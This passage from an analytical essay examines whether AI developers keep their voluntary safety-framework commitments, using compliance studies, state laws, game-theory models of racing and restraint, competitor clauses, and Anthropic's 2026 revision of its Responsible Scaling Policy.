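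Google DeepMind made comparable changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. It also replaces the names of three councils that reviewed safety decisions with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

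SaferAI acknowledges that a company may drop a number because it learned the number was wrong, and may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public text. The study also lists only the changes that lowered a score, so it isn't a full account of either revision. But neither company published reasons for the changes, so it is hard to tell whether they had learned something or were backing away from their commitments. Anthropic did explain at length why it was giving up its unilateral pause, which let readers judge the argument, but the promise was still weaker.

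### What companies did about an earlier set of promises

The most systematic evidence on whether companies keep their commitments comes from an earlier pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each of the 16 companies' documents for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

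The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which received 0% in the first calculation and 100% in the second. In both calculations, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

These zeros do not prove that companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and scored a company zero where they found nothing. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Some of the companies hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

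The scores can also be too generous. The average for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta received a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The results for public reporting are probably the study's best evidence that companies fell short of what they had promised. Missing public evidence is harder to excuse here than for other commitments, because the companies had promised to publish. The average score for this commitment was 64%, and only five of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers may have missed a document, but a report that can't be found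 with a diligent search does little to inform the public.

All five belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members averaged 74% across all the commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members, but companies that already took the commitments seriously may have been more likely to join. The commitments also fitted the members' businesses best.

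No comparable study shows what companies did before they signed, so it is unclear how much the pledge changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps after six months, explaining what they did to meet each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its actions alongside its commitments, and other companies could easily copy this approach.

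### Evidence on the frameworks themselves

Evidence about compliance with the safety frameworks is more scattered. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Outsiders could notice this apparent breach because the promise was about publication. They would have had no similar way of knowing if xAI had skipped an internal test.

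The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a broader but less direct view. It grades nine developers on their safety frameworks, with results from B- to F, and finds that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also contrasts the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

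In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. xAI had a framework but still received an F, as did DeepSeek and Mistral, which lacked a full framework and ranked below xAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Because the scores combine frameworks with governance, transparency, documented harms and other matters, a company's overall grade is poor evidence that it kept or broke any one promise.

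Legal enforcement could eventually provide firmer evidence. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, misstates its compliance or does not report an incident. Private citizens cannot sue over these failures. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

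California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under its law by early December 2026. This may be because companies are complying, because officials are making inquiries in private, or because the law is new. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It lists how detailed the frameworks must be among the choices California faces in implementing the law. SaferAI points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. If the state penalises companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves, cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less.

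Illinois has gone further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to have independent auditors check every year whether they comply with their frameworks. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls this the first such requirement in any American state. The audits start in 2028, and the public will see redacted summaries. The audits should reveal some gaps between promises and practice where a framework contains definite duties. But where a company has promised only to "consider" a measure, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company discussed it.

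### Frameworks as working documents

Vague wording is reasonable to the extent that AI developers are preparing for capabilities that do not yet exist, with tests that may be obsolete within a year. A precise threshold fixed too early could make a company focus on the wrong danger. SaferAI therefore distinguishes frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and finds the current ones better suited to learning.

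The frameworks have strengths as internal checks. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer helps decide whether a model may proceed, and staff can report breaches to that officer anonymously. These arrangements can make it easier for an employee to raise an objection and harder for a manager to ignore it, even if the public never hears about the case. Companies may also do more internally than they are willing to promise in public.

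If the frameworks are working documents, revision should improve them. The results so far are mixed. The Future of Life Institute found fuller frameworks in 2026, but several companies weakened their promises to pause. A company can learn from both kinds of change, but a developer deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know what its competitors will do when their own tests show danger. It cannot learn that from frameworks that leave those companies free to decide later.

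## When copying is enough: the incentives behind restraint

A developer that delays a model to test it bears the whole loss from the delay, but everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the extra safety. Economists call such a benefit a public good because people enjoy it whether or not they contributed to it, and they usually expect too few people to contribute. The third premise of the argument for replacement conflicts with this expectation, because it holds that adopters keep their promises even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage and rivals do not do the same. But there are exceptions to the expectation, and they indicate where copying could work without any authority above the companies.

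### Five developers and one safeguard

Suppose each of five developers can adopt a safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before a release. A developer that adopts it loses 10, and each of the five, including the adopter, gains 4, because a disaster at any one developer would hurt them all. The numbers are only illustrative.

A developer that adopts the commitment alone gives up 10 and gets back 4, so it loses 6. If all five adopt it, each gives up 10 and gets back 20, so each gains 10. But a developer that free rides while the other four adopt gives up nothing and gains 16.

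A developer is always 6 better off refusing, however many others adopt. Five self-interested developers therefore all refuse and get nothing, when they could have had 10 each. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). His opening example was ice hockey players who went without helmets, partly because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that this was foolish but said he did it because the others did. He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

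Copying can't solve this version of the problem, because a developer has just as much reason to refuse the safeguard when four rivals have adopted it as when none have.

### When reputation makes a safeguard worth copying

Now suppose an adopter also gains 2 in reputation for each other developer that has adopted. A lone company that publishes its test results may get little credit, because customers have nothing to compare them with. Once most companies publish, customers and job applicants may start to look for the results.

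| Other developers that adopt | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from adopting, no reputational gain | Payoff from adopting, with reputational gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -6 | -6 |
| 1 | 4 | -2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 18 |

The reputational gain creates an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint only if enough others show it. If fewer than three others have adopted, a developer does better by refusing. With three, it does equally well either way, and with four, it gains 2 by adopting. Universal adoption can therefore last without enforcement, because quitting would lower a developer's payoff from 18 to 16. But universal refusal can last too, since the first developer to adopt loses 6.

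Getting from one outcome to the other is difficult. When three developers have adopted, each gets 6 but could get 8 by quitting, so all three must forgo the extra 2 until a fourth joins. A joint announcement by all five would avoid this problem. A summit can arrange one without any power to punish, and developers' concern for their reputations can then keep them committed. This may explain some of the Seoul summit's effect on the number of published frameworks.

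Real developers also differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold and illustrated it with a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost identical.

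The same can happen with five developers. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all of them adopt. If the second developer instead wants to see two others adopt first, only the first adopts. Granovetter concluded that inferring people's attitudes from what a group does is risky. The number of AI developers with published frameworks stopped growing at twelve, but this doesn't prove that the remaining companies opposed the idea, since some may have been waiting for a competitor that was also waiting.

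### Why a treaty can stall as well

The same incentives apply to international agreements. Barrett points out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that nobody can force a country to join an agreement and that members can withdraw. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members do better by staying than by leaving.

Suppose that, in the original example without the reputational gain, the members of such an agreement decide together whether to adopt the safeguard. Two members would each gain 8 and lose 10, so they would not adopt it. Three would each gain 12 and lose 10, leaving them 2 better off. Three is therefore the smallest coalition that benefits its members, a number that Schelling called *k*. The two outsiders would do much better, with 12 each.

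A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would drop the safeguard because it would no longer be worthwhile for them, and the departing member's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. In a coalition of four, each member gets 6. If one leaves, the other three still have reason to continue, so the departing member gets 12 without adopting the safeguard. Because leaving a coalition of four brings a gain of 6, the agreement doesn't grow beyond three members.

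The five developers together gain 30 from this agreement, compared with 50 if everyone adopted and nothing if each decided alone. The agreement helps because its members adopt together or not at all. Without it, even three adopters would not all continue, because any one of them could raise its gain from 2 to 8 by quitting while the others continued.

Barrett (1998) proved a general version of this result in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. Full participation can be stable when there is little to gain from it. If each safeguard in the example were worth 2.2 to each developer instead of 4, four adopters would each get 8.8 at a cost of 10, so only a coalition of all five would be worthwhile. Each member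 would gain just 1, but the agreement would end if any of them left.

A treaty that does not change the payoffs therefore only partly improves on copying. To bring in all five developers, a treaty would have to lower the payoff from refusing by more than 6, for example through a fine or through restrictions on trade with outsiders, which the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used.

### Risks set by the least careful developer

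The example has so far assumed that safeguards add up, so that three are worth three times as much as one. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution, as with the links of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a cure and one success is enough. He showed that, compared with the additive case, voluntary contributions fall less far short of what is needed under the weakest-link rule and further short under the best-shot rule.

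Now suppose the five safeguards are worth 20 to each developer if all five adopt, and nothing otherwise. Nobody can free ride, because a developer that refuses loses its own benefit, and its net payoff falls from 10 to 0. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for the predicted pattern, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

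This is encouraging for copying only if every developer values the shared benefit more than what it gives up. If one developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and refuses, the other four each lose 10 and gain nothing. A developer that doubts the last one will join has good reason not to start.

Most AI risks probably fall between simple addition and a pure weakest link. Suppose each of the five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If four developers reduce their risk to 1%, the total falls to 13.5%, and if all five do, it falls to 4.9%. Restraint by four developers therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction. But even if those four eliminated their risks, the total would still be 10% unless the fifth reduced its risk too.

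Newcomers can also undo the gains. If all five developers are careful and a sixth arrives with a 10% risk, the total rises from 4.9% to 14.4%. Schelling made the same point about whaling. If enough ships hunt without limit, restraint is not worthwhile for the other whalers, however many of them practice it. For copying to be enough, each new company would have to adopt the promises that existing companies had already made.

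### Races for a lead

In these examples, the burden of a safeguard doesn't depend on what rivals do, but in a race its main drawback may be falling behind them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

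The result also depends on the number of teams (*n*), the maximum skill (*μ*) and enmity (*e*). Skill varies between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters a great deal compared with cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But lowering safety also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

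When the importance of skill (*μ*) and the enmity between teams (*e*) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity among the five reduces it to 60%, as does doubling the importance of skill. Mutual trust and mergers therefore lower the risk, because trust reduces enmity and mergers reduce the number of teams.

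More surprisingly, knowing teams' skill levels tends to increase the danger. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody knows anyone's skill, but about 67% if teams know their own skill or everyone's. This is because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal.

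Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can respond to each other over time. Each can speed up or slow down its AI development at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but once the leader's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

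The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, the companies race, and no promise to keep pace on safety lasts. If it is high, keeping pace on safety remains an equilibrium but racing regardless of the rival does not, because a leader gains by slowing at least briefly. Between these levels both outcomes are possible, as in the assurance game. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The loss is small but enough to stop a self-interested company from slowing first.

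*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* includes a simpler game with the same three ranges. If both players develop safely, each gets 59. A lone unsafe player gets 121.6, but only if it avoids a disaster that would leave it with nothing. If the risk of that disaster is below about 51.5%, both develop unsafely. If it is above about 92.1%, both develop safely. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. The percentages depend on the payoffs the researchers chose, but in this game the risk has to be very high before players will develop safely without trusting each other to do the same.

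According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Public support for a joint slowdown does not show who would keep to it. Leaders in an assurance game would voice such support, but so might leaders in the free-rider game, because every player there also prefers universal restraint (a payoff of 10) to none (a payoff of 0).

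In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimated how much one company's restraint could achieve. His model has three companies, which divide their computing power between serving customers, safety and research on more capable models. When they race, they use half of it for capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model puts the risk of catastrophe during that time at 75%, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would lengthen to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

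If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. One company's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. A voluntary pledge by all three to stay at the slower pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Most of the pressure to speed up comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and any company that leaves it improves its rivals' odds of winning.

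Safeguards that don't limit the pace of development can also lead companies to race harder. Gan applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not pace. If every company raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the capability research share would rise from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%, but a common rule on speed with the same safety effort would lower it to about 4%.

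Gan describes these figures as illustrations, and they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also fixes each company's research share for the whole period, so a company cannot slow down and then speed up if its rivals fail to follow.

Other recent models reach different conclusions about whether restraint is possible. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)* concludes that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to wait, because it enters every player's payoff identically and cancels out. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.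 In its two-player model, the smaller the advantage of winning over losing safely, the less reason the players have to race.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one developer's choice changes the danger it faces. If a catastrophe is equally likely whatever a company does, the catastrophe's severity gives that company no reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's own speed determines the danger, so the leader can benefit from restraint. This model fits a developer with a clear lead better than it fits one of many companies at about the same level.

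Developers may also disagree about how dangerous their models are. A company that believes the risk is low will want to race even if its rivals believe everyone would gain from slowing down. Tests that all developers trust could narrow this disagreement, but a company can copy a rival's policy without sharing its view of the risk.

### Which safeguards copying can spread

Real safeguards differ in how they affect the developer that adopts them. Few figures on their costs are public, so the sorting below is a matter of judgement.

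| Effect on the adopter | Version of the example | Likely safeguards | What can spread them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for itself | Costs 3 and returns 4 to its owner | Protecting model weights from ordinary thieves; finding faults that would embarrass the company at launch | Self-interest, with copying to speed it up |
| Pays if others follow | Costs 10 and returns 4, plus 2 for each other adopter | Publishing test results; outside audits; reporting incidents | Copying, once enough companies have adopted |
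| Costs the lead | Costs 10 and returns 4, and each company that refuses takes 2 of the adopter's business | Pausing training; delaying or restricting a profitable model | A common rule with penalties, or a danger so great that restraint pays |

Developers need no international agreement to adopt a safeguard that saves them more than it costs, at least up to a point. A developer has good reason to stop a competitor from stealing its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. It has less reason to pay for protection against a hostile government's best hackers, because the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. Self-interest alone may therefore produce less security than the public needs.

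Copying has its best chance of replacing international governance with safeguards that benefit a developer if others follow, such as publishing test results. But Wang and colleagues found published safety evaluations from only a minority of the companies that made the White House commitments, so companies outside the leading group seem to have felt little pressure to follow at that time.

Safeguards that make a developer give up its lead are much harder to spread. In that version of the example, a developer that adopts alone ends up with -14. If all five adopt, each still gets 10, but a developer that refuses while the other four adopt gets 24, so the gain from refusing is 14, up from 6 in the original version. If only three adopt, each of them now loses 2 instead of gaining 2.

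The frameworks fit this pattern. Almost all of them cover the security of model weights, but their promises to halt development are weak, and several leading developers have retreated from promises to pause. They may have had other reasons, such as concluding that a pause would not have made anyone safer. But incentives explain why developers retreated mostly from the promise that would put them at the greatest disadvantage if their rivals went ahead.

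A safeguard can also move from one group to another. An extra month of testing may be good for a company's reputation when the company leads by a year, but could make it lose first place when rivals are a few weeks behind. Companies may therefore struggle to keep promises that were easy to copy early in a race, just as the models become dangerous.

### Repeated dealings, law and conscience

These models leave out that developers deal with one another year after year, that laws apply to them, and that many of their employees care about safety for its own sake. Each of these could make restraint more likely than the examples suggest.

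According to Barrett (1999), the lack of a central authority is fatal to the collective good when players meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating if another does. In the five-developer example, suppose that all five adopt safeguards every year and would all stop for good as soon as one refused. A developer that refuses gets 16 that year and nothing afterwards, while one that continues gets 10 every year. A developer does at least as well by continuing if it values each year's payoff at least 37.5% as much as the previous year's. For safeguards that would make a developer lose the lead, the figure is about 58%.

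An established company would normally pass this test, but the threat of punishment can fail for two reasons. First, punishment also hurts the companies that impose it. If one developer refuses and the other four keep cooperating, each of the four still gets 6, but if they all stop they get nothing. The developer that refused can therefore reasonably expect them to continue. Second, the race may have a last round. If a company thinks one more year's lead would put it permanently ahead, the threat of losing cooperation afterwards will hardly deter it.

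Companies must also notice a breach before they can respond to it, and they may misread what their rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sustain restraint by threatening to race if either breaks it, provided that they are better off under restraint than in a race. But if companies can see a rival's new model only when it is deployed, a long delay before deployment lets the rival build a lead in secret. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough.

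This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because a team that learns of a close rival can only cut corners in a single contest, whereas in a continuing one it can make its restraint depend on its rival's. Repeated dealings therefore strengthen the case for copying, but they also make it important for someone to check what developers do inside their companies.

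Law, by contrast, changes the payoffs. A penalty above 6 would make the safeguard in the original example worthwhile whatever other developers did. But developers would then be adopting it because of the law, not because of copying, and a national law wouldn't bind developers outside its jurisdiction. If it made four of the five developers adopt the safeguard, the fifth would get 16 as a free rider, just as it would if the four had volunteered.

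There is some evidence that people act on conscience. Harrison and Hirshleifer observe that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, though they attribute part of this to situations in which everyone's contribution matters. In the example, moderate concern for others is enough to make a developer adopt even when nobody follows. A developer that adopts alone loses 6 and gives the other four a total benefit of 16, so it will adopt if it values their benefit at least 37.5% as much as its own.

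A conscientious developer can therefore make the first move that an assurance game requires, but it is less able to restrain a rival that doesn't share its concern. If four conscientious developers reduce their risks to 1% and a fifth stays at 10%, the fifth alone is more than twice as dangerous as the other four together. If the four slow down to become safer, the fifth may also take the lead.

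## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several developers have said in advance that they expect to lose their lead if they hold back while others go ahead. They did so by adding a competitor clause to their safety frameworks, which lets a company weaken its safeguards, or requires it to strengthen them, depending on what rivals do. These clauses are useful evidence on the third premise because developers use them to state what they would do if keeping a promise put them at a disadvantage and rivals were not making the same sacrifice.

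### Clauses that loosen and clauses that tighten

Under a loosening clause, a company starts with strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless. Under a tightening clause, it starts with weaker safeguards and must raise them if rivals do better. If five developers all have loosening clauses, strong safeguards last until one of them lowers its own. If all five have tightening clauses that apply only when every rival is already careful, they can all stay careless without breaking a promise.

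When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested a loosening clause. A developer could continue building more capable models if it believed that rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR and later led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 revision, quotes the suggestion in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

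According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, covered much more ordinary situations. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

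OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
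- It must still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the rival's.

Outsiders could easily tell whether OpenAI had made the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second may add little risk. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival.

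Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month allowed for rivals' actions less directly. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model might not cross them if it offered only help that a rival's model already provided.

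### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy in much firmer terms than the policy's escape clause suggested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 no longer contains this commitment.

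Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the industry. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing model weights, a measure it had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

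An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The last row of this table adds the situation the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
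| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
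| A competitor is close behind or ahead and has weak safeguards | No specific commitment | No |

The third premise is about the situation in the last row. Anthropic promises to delay only when its lead is large enough to allow a delay or when its competitors are already careful. It also promises to match a competitor's better safeguards, whatever its other competitors do, but only if those safeguards are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for that competitor. Anthropic need not hold back a model while it catches up.

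The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model could therefore be dangerous in other ways, for example by helping to make biological weapons, without triggering either promise.

By version 3.4, published in July 2026 and still the newest in mid-November, Anthropic had kept all three competitor commitments and added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they did not cover. Anthropic says this addition clarified a freedom it already had. The July revision also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. A model no longer counts if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without that model.

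Version 3.0 added two publications to make up for some of what it removed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company explains why it considers the risks of its models justified. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

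### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. Its argument has four steps:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on the actions of several developers.
2. If one developer pauses, others with weaker protections may go ahead.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
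4. A pause by one developer could therefore make the world less safe, so Anthropic should not commit to one regardless of what others do.

The risk is clearly shared. In the earlier example of five developers that each pose a 10% risk, a developer that cuts its own risk to 1% lowers the total only from 41% to 35%. This shows that one company's caution achieves little, but not that it does harm.

Karnofsky is confident that some rivals would go ahead. He thinks certain companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. A company that hopes to overtake the leaders may prefer a race to universal restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of AI companies also described intense pressure not to slow down alone. However, developers that accept the argument help make its premise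 true, because they become rivals that others expect to go ahead.

The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is much less certain. In Gan's model, one company's restraint makes its rivals race less and lowers the risk. Anthropic could reply that such a model omits its influence on other companies and on policy. That influence is difficult to measure and would have to be large to outweigh the effect on the race. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

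Even if every step of the argument is right, it supports a conditional promise, which Anthropic already had in its escape clause. Karnofsky bases his case for going further on what he saw while working on the policy.

One problem was that the next set of safeguards was not feasible. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain capabilities. Its leaders thought this was reasonably likely to happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

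According to Karnofsky, the old policy also created enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force Anthropic to pause and do the company great damage. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt the pressure himself. This is a serious problem for any framework in which developers evaluate their own models. Possible solutions include removing the required pause or having someone else do the evaluation.

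Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone, because there is a wide "grey zone" between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show it is high. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs make weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Other companies and governments might therefore treat a pause as a false alarm.

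Karnofsky believes Anthropic's old policy made its models harder to trick into giving weapons advice than they would otherwise have been, because the published goal led many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He thinks a framework works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. This supports the claim that voluntary frameworks help, but not the third premise. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy, and he agrees with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies."

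### Broken promise or honest correction?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three choices Anthropic would have had if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the third choice, which was to drop the promise openly and add other measures. They also value the Risk Reports because they cover models the company uses internally but has not released.

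Their concerns are mostly about accountability. They think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting such risks would attract less attention than a pause. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably third-party governance of all relevant developers, with countries harmonising their rules.

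Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 a matter of trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. Anthropic's defence is that it could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. But it put the commitment in the opening lines and the exception in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

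How long the promise lasted matters more to the third premise than whether Anthropic acted dishonourably. The company withdrew it when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it at great expense. Competitors will reasonably assume that other promises to pause may also be withdrawn. Some supporters expected this weakness from the start. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of the policies, said that voluntary action by companies "isn’t enough" and that a large risk would call for regulation and eventually international coordination.

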